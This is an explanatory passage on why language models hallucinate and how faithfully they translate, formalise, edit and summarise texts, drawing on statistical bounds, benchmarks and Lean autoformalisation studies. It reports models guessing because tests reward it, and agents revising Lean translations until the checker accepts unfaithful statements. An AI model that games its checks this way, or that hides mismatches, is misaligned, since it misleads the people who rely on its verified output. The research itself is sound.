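The guessing model gives each date for an unfamiliar person a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as wrong, including the right one, and so misclassifies half of the items about unfamiliar people. The model that abstains only when it lacks the answer classifies dates no better, but it makes no errors in its answers because it is not calibrated. It answers "I don't know" to a fifth of the questions, a response that never appears in the training text.

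The argument does not depend on transformers or on predicting one token at a time. It assumes that the training text contains no errors and that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions fail.

The argument's most important assumption is that pretraining makes δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training penalty as the probabilities of all accepted answers are scaled together. If the slope is not zero, a small change in scale would lower the penalty. A flexible enough model that has reached a minimum of the penalty should therefore have a small δ. This reasoning doesn't apply to later stages of training, which have other goals.

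For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of the once-seen bound. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N. In the example with 100 million statements, sr is 0.2 and the next two terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. Unlike the earlier formula, this one gives a useful result for birthdays. With only a million statements, however, the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8 per cent.

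### Adding "I don't know" to the training text

Base models would still guess if their training text included examples of people saying "I don't know" instead of always giving an answer. The theorem from Kalai and colleagues already allows for such examples.

Suppose the training text gives "I don't know" as the answer to a tenth of the birthday questions, chosen at random, and a fifth of all questions are about people whose birthdays never appear in the text. The calibrated model in Kalai and colleagues' proof then abstains on a tenth of the questions, whether or not it has learned the person's birthday. It guesses on the other nine-tenths of the questions about unfamiliar people, so its error rate falls only from 19.9 to 18.0 per cent. If half the answers in the text were "I don't know", the error rate would fall to about 10 per cent, but the model would decline half of the questions it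 could have answered.

Writers say "I don't know" when they lack knowledge themselves, but a model needs to abstain when the gap is in its own knowledge. Examples of "I don't know" would help more if they matched the model's gaps, but those gaps depend on the rest of the training data. Training a model only to imitate text doesn't teach it to treat its own gaps differently from the writer's.

### Why guessing pays in tests

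Later training could teach a model to abstain at the right times. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the opposite, because developers want their models to do well on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer with some invented details. The title of a later version of the paper, for the journal Nature, emphasizes this point: *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

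A typical test gives one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p marks on average. Even a randomly guessed birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a mark, while abstaining earns nothing, so a model gets the highest expected score by never abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) marks for a wrong answer. The average value of a guess is then

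p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. The table shows the average number of marks for a guess. An abstention always scores zero.

| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
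| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt them, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the threshold, because the penalty determines whether an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth giving.

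The calculation proves that guessing is the best strategy in an ordinary test, which explains why a developer who reduces guessing may see a model's scores fall. It doesn't show how much of the hallucination in real models comes from such tests, since developers can reward a model for behaviour that the tests don't score.

None of this makes errors unavoidable. The database-and-calculator system that Kalai and colleagues describe never hallucinates, and it satisfies their inequality because it is badly calibrated. On OpenAI's summary page, they explain that accuracy can never reach 100 per cent because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

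### What unlimited examples can teach

In these bounds, errors come from facts that happen to be missing from the training data. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced another branch of the theory in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). It concerns whether a model that receives an endless supply of examples will eventually stop making errors.

In this setting, a language is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements of some kind. An adversary secretly picks one language from a list given to the algorithm and reveals its strings one at a time, so that each eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must produce one of its own, without feedback on whether its earlier ones were right. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is new and belongs to the secret language.

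Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that one algorithm succeeds for every language on every such list, even an infinite one. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that, for most lists, no algorithm can work out which language the adversary picked. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes generation as much more tractable than identification. However, the theorem does not establish when the errors will stop. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that this can depend on both the language and the order in which its strings appear.

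A toy example shows how an algorithm can produce valid strings without identifying the language. Suppose tickets are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and either all of them are valid or exactly one is void. The possible languages are "all numbers", "all numbers except 1", "all numbers except 2" and so on. The adversary reveals valid tickets in any order, and the algorithm has to name other valid tickets.

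One successful strategy is to always name the number after the highest one revealed so far. If ticket 50 is void, the algorithm will make an error whenever the highest number revealed is 49. Once the adversary reveals a ticket above 50, the algorithm will never make an error again. But it can never determine whether there is a void ticket, because a number that has not appeared yet might be void or might be revealed later.

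This strategy ignores most of the valid tickets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their general algorithm has a similar weakness, and asked whether any algorithm could avoid it. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most lists none can. They call a model consistent if, as its training data grow, the probability that it can output anything invalid or already in the data falls to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string not in the data rises to one. They showed that a large class of models, including those that predict one token at a time, cannot have both properties. A model with breadth must therefore hallucinate, meaning that it can produce strings outside the language.

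The tickets show why. Suppose an algorithm could eventually name all the valid tickets not yet revealed, and no others, whichever language the adversary picked. The adversary can defeat it as follows:

1. Hold back ticket 1 and reveal the others in order. As far as the algorithm can tell, ticket 1 may be void, so it must eventually stop including ticket 1 among the tickets it might name.
2. As soon as it does so, reveal ticket 1. Excluding it was a mistake.
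3. Hold back some other ticket that has not appeared yet, and repeat the process with it.

If the adversary continues forever, every ticket appears, so all of them were valid. But the algorithm excluded a valid ticket infinitely many times, so it never settled on the right set. If it had instead kept including a ticket that had not yet appeared, it would have failed in the case where that ticket was void.

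Kalavasis and colleagues prove that consistency and breadth are compatible for every list of languages if the examples also include invalid strings, and each example is labelled valid or invalid. The algorithm can then treat every ticket as valid until an example shows that it is void. They suggest that feedback after pretraining, which marks some of a model's outputs as bad, could have the same effect.

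Breadth is a very demanding requirement. In the ticket game, an algorithm lacks breadth if there is even one valid ticket it can't name. A model reporting a document only needs to produce one faithful report with enough coverage; it doesn't have to be capable of producing every one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out faithful reporting, though it does suggest that examples of good reports alone may not teach a model exactly which reports are faithful.

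### How often models invent answers

Testing the once-seen bound on a commercial model would be difficult because a researcher would need to know how often each fact appeared in the training data and how likely the model was to state it in any wording. Kalai and Vempala admit that their measure of calibration is impractical to compute for many models, and recommend using artificial data in which every fact has a single standard wording. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) empirically studied the relationship between hallucination, once-seen facts and calibration.

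Public benchmarks use a simpler measure, the number of wrong answers that finished models give to "closed-book" questions, which come without a source. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The test deducts marks for wrong answers but not for abstentions, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

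The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. If a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25 per cent, although only 10 per cent of its responses were wrong.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a hallucination rate of 91 per cent on an earlier version of the test, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed a rate of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model, and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, but that can hardly account for such a large difference.

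A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In June 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the list, at 1 per cent. When it did not answer correctly, it must nearly always have abstained or given a partial answer.

The net score gives a fuller picture. It runs from −100 to 100, and is zero when a model gives as many right answers as wrong ones. If it is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, we can work out roughly how often the leading models erred:

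| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 54 | About 59% | About 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 46 | 68% | About 22% | About 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1, from Anthropic, had the highest accuracy of any model on the list, so it would have ranked first on a test that didn't penalize wrong answers. But it seems to have given over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

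These results don't contradict the once-seen bound, which concerns base models. They fit Kalai and colleagues' view that a finished model can avoid most invented answers by abstaining. The results can't confirm the bound either, because the questions are not a random sample of facts from the training data, and the hallucination rate leaves out everything the model knows.

### When the fact is in the prompt

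Suppose the leaflet about the Ostrey bridge was never in a model's training data. The model can only guess the leaflet's date or abstain, unless the leaflet is in its prompt. If it is, the model can look up the date, so the date is no longer an arbitrary fact. The once-seen bound doesn't apply in that case, because it assumes that the right answer is random even for someone who has read the prompt.

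The more general inequality still applies, since a question c can include a whole document. But if the model can distinguish faithful answers from unfaithful ones, err_iiv is close to zero and the inequality no longer requires any errors. It requires errors only when a model distinguishes the two poorly even though it has the source.

Kalai and colleagues give an example of such a failure. A trigram model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind", and then do the same for a sentence that starts with "He". It predicts each word from only the previous two, so after "out of" it gives the same probabilities in both cases and must be wrong at least half the time on average. The first word of the prompt determines the answer, but the model can't use it. A transformer with the whole source in its context window doesn't have this limitation.

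A modern model can still answer incorrectly when the prompt contains all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. The researchers therefore attribute the error to a poor model for the task rather than to missing information.

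Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why errors about a supplied source must occur. A program that can reliably check answers against the source can discard those that fail, provided it is free to return nothing when every answer fails. Kalai and Vempala also note that OpenAI, when developing GPT-4, reported a larger reduction in such errors than in errors about the world.

Imitation can still make a model unfaithful. People often add details when they summarise, like the journalist who supplied the year of the London mayoral election, and a base model that predicts such summaries well will add details about as often. Even if every added detail is true, the training text contains errors of fidelity. Better examples can help here, though, because anyone with the source can find the additions and remove them.

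Tests can also reward unfaithful answers. If a leaflet does not name the architect of a bridge and a test gives marks only for the correct name, the model scores best by guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a search tool does not remove this incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails. A test of fidelity can remove the incentive by giving full marks for "the leaflet does not name the architect".

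## Can meaning be carried faithfully into another language or notation?

Checking a translation requires judging meaning, and competent readers can disagree. Mathematics is an unusually clear test case. In autoformalisation, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical prose into a language that a computer can check, such as Lean. A Lean statement has only one meaning, so only the prose can be vague.

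### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. Naskręcki (2026), in *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, shows how a bad translation can pass this check. The claim to translate is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Here are a faithful version and an unfaithful one, without their proofs:

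```
theorem faithful   (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : 2 < p) : Odd p
theorem unfaithful (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

Both lines take a natural number p, assume that it is prime, and conclude that it is odd. The first also assumes that p is greater than 2, as the claim does, while the second assumes that p is 4. Since 4 is not prime, the second statement can never be false, and Lean accepts a very short proof of it. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that 3, 5 or 7 is odd.

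A reader who knows Lean would notice this mistake at once, but it would be much harder to notice if the extra assumption were one of dozens or part of a definition in another file. The kernel can't catch the mistake, because it checks the proof against the Lean statement and doesn't check whether that statement matches the English sentence.

### OpenAI's two versions of a proof

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that are both called autoformalisation. In the first, the AI starts from a faithful Lean version of a theorem and must find any proof of it. In the second, it must translate a whole text, including the reasoning. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true, but only success at the second shows that the proof in the text is right.

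In a common procedure, the AI drafts a Lean proof with the written one as a guide, then revises it until Lean accepts it. This appears to translate the written proof, but it only checks that the Lean proof is valid, not that it follows the written argument. If the written proof contains an error, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published the proof both as a 166-page paper and in Lean. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* quoted a mathematical physicist who thought nobody had yet checked the whole paper by hand. The Lean version was therefore the main reason to trust the result.

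Bastounis and colleagues compared the two versions and described two differences. First, a lemma involves four derivatives in one version and five in the other. Second, the versions differ in an inequality used to prove that two solutions with the same data must have the same velocity. The proof aims to show that w, the difference between the two velocities, is zero. To keep the calculation within a bounded region, it multiplies by a function that fades to zero at a distance proportional to R. It then needs an upper bound on a term that involves the pressure where the function fades. Let B measure the size of w in the region, A measure how steeply w changes there, and C be a constant.

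| Version | Upper bound on the pressure term |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1) × B^(1/2) + B^(3/4)/R^(3/4)] |
| Lean | C × [(B^(1/2) + 1) × (A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)] |

The final terms agree once the factor 1/R is multiplied in, but A appears only in the Lean version. The paper derives its bound from a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem for its bound, but using that case requires introducing the rate of change of w.

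The two inequalities are consistent. If w is zero, as the proof concludes, then A, B and the pressure term are all zero. The paper's bound is then zero and the Lean bound is C/R², so both hold. But Lean has checked only the formalized proof, so anyone relying on the paper's argument still has to check it separately.

According to the German radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova, the researchers noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. When they then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about this particular inequality, the model described the difference in just over three minutes. The researchers also expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the related Euler equations, but they have only examined it preliminarily.

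Deutschlandfunk Nova reported that OpenAI had confirmed the discrepancy. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company said its models might have produced two different proofs. OpenAI's Lean code, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, is described as providing formal versions of the paper's "results", which need not include its reasoning.

The Lean proof correctly establishes that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which the equations have no solution that stays well-behaved for all time. The Hindustan Times reported that Hansen also believes the Lean code contains a real solution. The dispute is about whether the Lean proof matches the prose. A valid proof can still be an unfaithful translation of a particular paper, just as the corrected date of the Ostrey bridge is true but unfaithful to the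 leaflet.

The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. That person needs to compare the final Lean statement, and the definitions it uses, with the problem as mathematicians pose it. But mathematicians also read proofs to find methods they can use elsewhere, and a faulty written argument could mislead them even if its conclusion were true.

### A number that may not exist

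Bastounis and colleagues also offer a theorem about translation. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients and picks one, p. The textbook defines n as the smallest natural number (counting from 0) for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r as 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is correct for every number r. However, r is a number only if n exists, and that depends on the polynomial:

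| Equation | Smallest n without a solution | r |
|---|---|---|
| x₁² + x₂² − n = 0 | 3 (0, 1 and 2 are sums of two squares, but 3 is not) | 1/4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 | None (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution) | Undefined |

In the second case, according to Bastounis and colleagues, no translation that Lean accepts can be faithful, because the textbook makes a claim about a number that doesn't exist. Yet it is easy to write one that Lean accepts, because Lean's library function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the algebra is then valid. An AI that revises its translation until Lean accepts it could stop there without detecting the problem.

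A translator that never makes this mistake and always reaches a verdict would have to determine whether such an n exists. This is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. For any particular n, a program can search for a solution to the equation, but if there is none, the search never ends. A device that solved the halting problem could determine in advance whether each search would succeed, so we could use it to test n = 0, then n = 1, and so on, looking for an equation without a solution. But if every equation has a solution, this outer search never ends either. The device can't determine that in advance, because it only works on ordinary programs, and the outer search uses the device itself. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no cleverer method can succeed for every polynomial if the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n.

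Problems of this kind form a hierarchy, which Bastounis and colleagues measure with the Solvability Complexity Index (SCI), the smallest number of nested limits a method needs to reach the right answer. The halting problem has an SCI of 1. A method can run the program for longer and longer and answer "never stops" until the program stops. Its answer changes at most once and is right in the end, but while the program is still running, nobody can be sure the current answer is final.

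Determining whether n exists has an SCI of 2. The definition of n has a "there is" (some n) followed by a "for every" (all possible solutions fail), and each further switch between the two can raise the SCI by 1. Bastounis and colleagues construct families of definitions for which the existence question has an SCI of exactly 2, 3, 4 or any higher whole number. Each family has a finite SCI, but a translator for all such texts would have to handle every level, so no finite number of limits is enough and the SCI of the whole task is infinite. The paper's claim that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem" means that it is harder than any problem with a finite SCI.

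### How far the theorem reaches

Bastounis and colleagues describe these texts as ambiguous, but the word usually describes a sentence with more than one meaning, such as "An inspector visits every bridge". This could mean that one inspector visits them all or that some inspector visits each bridge, not necessarily the same one. A German translation can keep both readings, but a Lean translation has to put "there is an inspector" either before or after "for every bridge", and the order determines the meaning.

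Ordinary ambiguity like this limits fidelity. If both readings are equally likely in context, a translator who has to choose one will be wrong half the time, however capable. But the author can resolve the ambiguity by answering one question. If the author is unavailable, the translator can offer both versions and explain the difference.

The textbook's definition of n, by contrast, has only one reading, but it is unclear whether anything fits it. Asking the author may help, because the author may have a proof that n exists or may realise that the proof is missing. If the author doesn't know whether n exists either, asking what they meant won't settle the question.

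The theorem also requires the translator to respond to every text with either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible. If it may also decline, it can avoid this type of error by using n only after finding a Lean proof that n exists. It can prove that 3 has the required property for the first equation in the table, but it will find no such proof for the second and can give up after an hour. It will sometimes decline a text that it could have translated, like Imamura's systems, which avoid errors by leaving some questions unanswered. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a translator must sometimes answer "I don't know", and they describe designing trustworthy translators as a major open problem, not an impossible one.

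The most questionable assumption about fidelity is that the translator has to find out whether the source is right about n. Someone translating the textbook into German can write "let n be the smallest number such that ..." without knowing whether such a number exists. Similarly, a Lean translation can explicitly assume that n exists and prove the algebra under that assumption, and Lean will accept the proof whether or not n exists.

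Whether such a translation is faithful depends on how much a reader may infer. The textbook's definition makes no sense unless n exists, so the translation only makes explicit what the text takes for granted. A strict judge could still object that the textbook never states this assumption, and that the Lean theorem is vacuously true if n doesn't exist, like the theorem about a prime equal to 4. But that theorem's assumption, p = 4, has no basis in the source.

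Naskręcki describes a related solution from a real project. Lean's library gives the logarithm of 0 the value 0, although mathematicians leave it undefined. This mattered in a paper the project was formalising, so the project defined its expressions to return either a number or "none". It could then restrict each claim to cases where the expressions have values, as the paper does.

If such translations count as faithful, the theorem is mainly about truth. It shows that no program can always determine whether a text's definitions refer to anything, but a translator can report a definition without knowing this.

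Even on the stricter reading, the theorem is a worst-case result. It applies to any translator that a computer can run, including conventional software, and concerns an infinite family of texts. The proof constructs its hard cases by turning questions about arbitrary programs into polynomials, and it includes no estimate of how often similar cases occur in real textbooks. The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which arose because the AI was free to prove the same result in a different way.

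### How often Lean translations are faithful

In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote users of a Lean discussion forum who doubted that the translations were faithful. Meta claimed in its paper to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that, for the algebraic geometry book, the project had proved only what Lean's library already contained. Meta had checked the translations for fidelity mostly by using other AI systems.

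These comments are about Meta's project, not the theorem. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean user, made a more general criticism at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, he said AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

*Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. The researchers had AI agents formalise a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations in Lean. Lean's library covers very little of this subject, so the agents had to develop much of the theory themselves. They produced Lean statements with complete proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements (48 per cent), and Lean statements with unfinished proofs for another 12. These figures measure coverage, so the researchers had a language model judge fidelity separately.

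The judge considered whether the Lean statement and the textbook's statement imply each other. If they do, the translation is faithful. If only the Lean statement implies the textbook's, it is stronger than the original, which Meek and colleagues accept. If the Lean statement doesn't imply the textbook's, the translation is wrong. The judge also had to require that the two statements have similar meanings, since in strict logic any true statement implies any other true statement.

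Two of the researchers then graded 20 of the translations themselves. They agreed with the judge on all ten that it had approved and on eight of the ten that it had rejected. The sample is small, but it shows what kinds of error Lean lets through:

- The textbook defines three related quantities together, and the Lean version defines only one of them.
- A theorem acquires an extra condition on the size of a matrix.
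- A theorem about matrices of every size n becomes seven separate theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7.

The first is an omission, and the others replace a general claim with a narrower one. A reader who sees only that Lean accepted "Theorem 550A" would assume that the general claim has a proof.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the gap between the translations Lean accepts and those that are faithful. They gave eight systems 227 university-level statements to translate into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it and two language models from different families both judged it faithful. On a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human judges in 91.5 per cent of cases, and most of its mistakes were in rejecting faithful translations.

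The gap was largest for an AI agent that could use Lean and other tools while it worked. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of its translations, but only 57.7 per cent passed the full test. People reviewed all the translations that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected, and confirmed errors in about four-fifths of them, so more than a quarter of the agent's translations that Lean accepted were wrong. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in accepted translations, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the fidelity test, as one would expect if an AI revises its work mainly to satisfy the checker.

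Newer models did far better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had a pass rate of 83 per cent. GPT-5.2's own translations, made in a single attempt, had a pass rate of 21 per cent. The judge rejected 54 of the two newer models' translations that Lean had accepted, but a further review attributed only four of these rejections to translation errors. Those four are less than 1 per cent of the 454 translations the models attempted.

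The true error rate could be higher, because the further review covered only rejected translations, and the judge may have missed errors in the ones it passed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two reviewing models, so it assessed some of its own translations. However, Zhang and colleagues had validated the method against human judgements. Still, the results give no sign that undecidable definitions prevent good translations of ordinary university mathematics.

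The test used individual statements, which a person can compare with the original in a few minutes. Whole proofs are much harder to compare; Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has 13 million lines. One check is to have an AI translate the Lean text back into English without seeing the original, then compare the two English versions. Meek and colleagues used this method for statements, alongside direct comparison. Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back can also be unfaithful. An AI could hide a mismatch by writing the most likely version of the theorem instead of the one in the Lean text, so agreement between the two English versions is useful evidence but not proof.

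## How faithfully do language models treat the texts they are given?

Translating a text and then translating it back can also test how well a language model edits documents, because a program can compare the result with the original. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) used this method to measure how much of a document survives repeated editing.

### Twenty edits to one document

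DELEGATE-52, a test released in April 2026, pairs each editing task with another that undoes it. For example, a model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger. Each task starts a new session, so the model sees the current files but not the original, and any damage carries over to the next task. The main experiment runs ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 tasks.

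The documents are real and come from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python code. Most are several pages long, and the model also receives related documents that it doesn't need. A program scores the result by converting both versions of the document into structured data and comparing them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40 per cent each and the tips for 20 per cent. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. The score therefore drops when the model omits or alters content, but not when it rewords it.

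The 19 models lost about half the score on average. These were the best three:

| Model | Score after 2 tasks | Score after 20 tasks | Equivalent steady loss per task | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 1.1% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 1.6% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 1.7% | 55% |

These three lost an average of 25 per cent. If each of the 20 tasks did the same proportional damage, the loss per task, r, would satisfy (1 − r)²⁰ = 0.75. That makes r about 1.4 per cent, which many people would accept for a single edit.

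The real damage was much less even. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. Most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had none, yet critical failures caused 86 per cent of its total loss. If we apply that share to its average loss of 19 points, critical failures lowered each affected document's score by about 43 points, while smaller errors together lowered the average document's score by less than 3. Spot checks are therefore a poor safeguard. After the first round trip, only 6.5 per cent of its documents had had a critical failure, so someone who checked then would usually have found little wrong.

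The steady rate also predicts later scores poorly. In a longer experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 72.9 per cent after 20 tasks and 58.7 per cent after 100. If it had lost the same proportion in every block of 20, it would have scored 21 per cent after 100. One possible reason for the difference is that the longer runs reused the same few tasks, and content that had survived a task once may have been likely to survive it again. The scores were still falling at the end.

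Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors. The leading models' errors are harder to notice, because a ledger with a wrong amount looks as complete as the original.

Models scored lower on longer documents. After 20 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 per cent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 per cent on documents of about 10,000. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its score in the main experiment from 71.5 to 77.8 per cent. Scores also varied by field. Seventeen of the 19 models handled Python code with practically no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 per cent in only 11 of the 52 fields. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging files, were harder than local changes.

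When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for handling files and running code, the models' final scores fell by about six points on average. Ordinary software copies text perfectly, but the models often wrote out the new file themselves instead of running code to change the old one. The tools were basic, and better ones might have helped.

Repeatedly reorganising an entire document is much harder than correcting one paragraph, so these figures probably overstate the risk of a typical edit. They also go out of date quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o in the experiment scored only 14.7 per cent, and the newest models are from March 2026.

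### Unsupported sentences in summaries

A summary has to leave things out, so comparing it with the whole original would penalise even a good one. Researchers instead check whether the source supports each sentence. In October 2025, Ding and colleagues did this for 412 summaries by several models that had been instructed to rely only on the passage. Annotators judged about 76 per cent of the sentences faithful and 14 per cent unfaithful. Most of the rest fell into the disputed "out-dependent" category, which covers sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge.

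The share of unfaithful sentences ranged from 3 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 29 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small model. It was about 6 per cent for GPT-5.

Many of these errors attach a real detail to the wrong thing. One article reported that the fighter José Aldo would defend his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor, and a summary called it McGregor's eighth defence. Another described a day on which golfers equalled a record with five holes-in-one, and a summary gave the record to a player who had made two of them.

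The disputed sentences can matter more than the clear errors. Out-dependent sentences made up 8 per cent of the total, but about 15 per cent of GPT-5's sentences were either out-dependent or, much more rarely, ambiguous. Counting all of these as unfaithful raises GPT-5's share of unfaithful sentences from 6 to 21 per cent.

The share of summaries that contain an error is also higher than the share of sentences that do. The summaries averaged about five sentences. If each sentence has a 6 per cent chance of being unfaithful, independently of the others, the chance that a five-sentence summary contains at least one unfaithful sentence is 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 per cent. Independence is a reasonable assumption because Ding and colleagues found little sign that one unfaithful sentence makes another more likely.

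Automatic checks are not yet good enough to replace the annotators. The best checker in the study was GPT-5 with access to the web pages the annotators had used. Even with the disputed sentences removed, it caught only 69 per cent of the unfaithful sentences, and about a third of those it flagged were faithful.

Published error rates also depend heavily on how researchers choose the test material. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how faithfully they summarise, introduced a new dataset because the leading models' scores had bunched together. *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models' claims against artificial worlds, reports separate results for the 12 settings that models found hardest. The average hallucination rate in those settings was 17.1 per cent for GPT-5.5, 17.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and a slightly better 15.5 per cent for o3, an older model. Such figures help compare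 models, but they don't show how often ordinary summaries contain errors.

### Summaries that change a judgement

A summary can mislead even if the source supports every sentence in it. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether summaries of company reports lead to the same investment judgement as the reports themselves. The study used 300 sections of quarterly filings in which managers discuss their results, and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each text to between 4 and 5 per cent of its length. Two other models then read the original or the summary and judged the company's outlook as bad, neutral or good.

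The summary changed the judgement for 31.5 per cent of the filings and 24.9 per cent of the calls. Some of these changes were random, since the judging models sometimes gave a different judgement when they read the original again. But rereading changed only 7.0 per cent of judgements on filings and 5.7 per cent on calls, so most of the changes came from summarising.

Missing context, such as caveats and comparisons, was one cause of the changed judgements. Lee and colleagues broke the filings down into individual facts and classified each as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context made up 25 per cent of the facts in the filings but only 9 per cent of those in the summaries. When the researchers added the missing context to summaries that had changed a judgement, the original judgement returned in 37 per cent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts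 restored it in only 16 to 19 per cent.

A summary this short has to omit most of the filing, but it can keep the caveats. When the prompt asked the model to keep the details needed to interpret each point, the share of judgements on filings that changed fell from 31.5 to 21.2 per cent, and the summaries were almost the same length. The share fell to 19.5 per cent when two models wrote summaries and an AI agent chose between them by checking their disagreements against the source.

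The study measures only whether the summary and the source lead to the same conclusion, and a changed judgement isn't necessarily a worse one. The judges were AI models, so the results don't show how often a human investor would change their mind.

### Corrections nobody asked for

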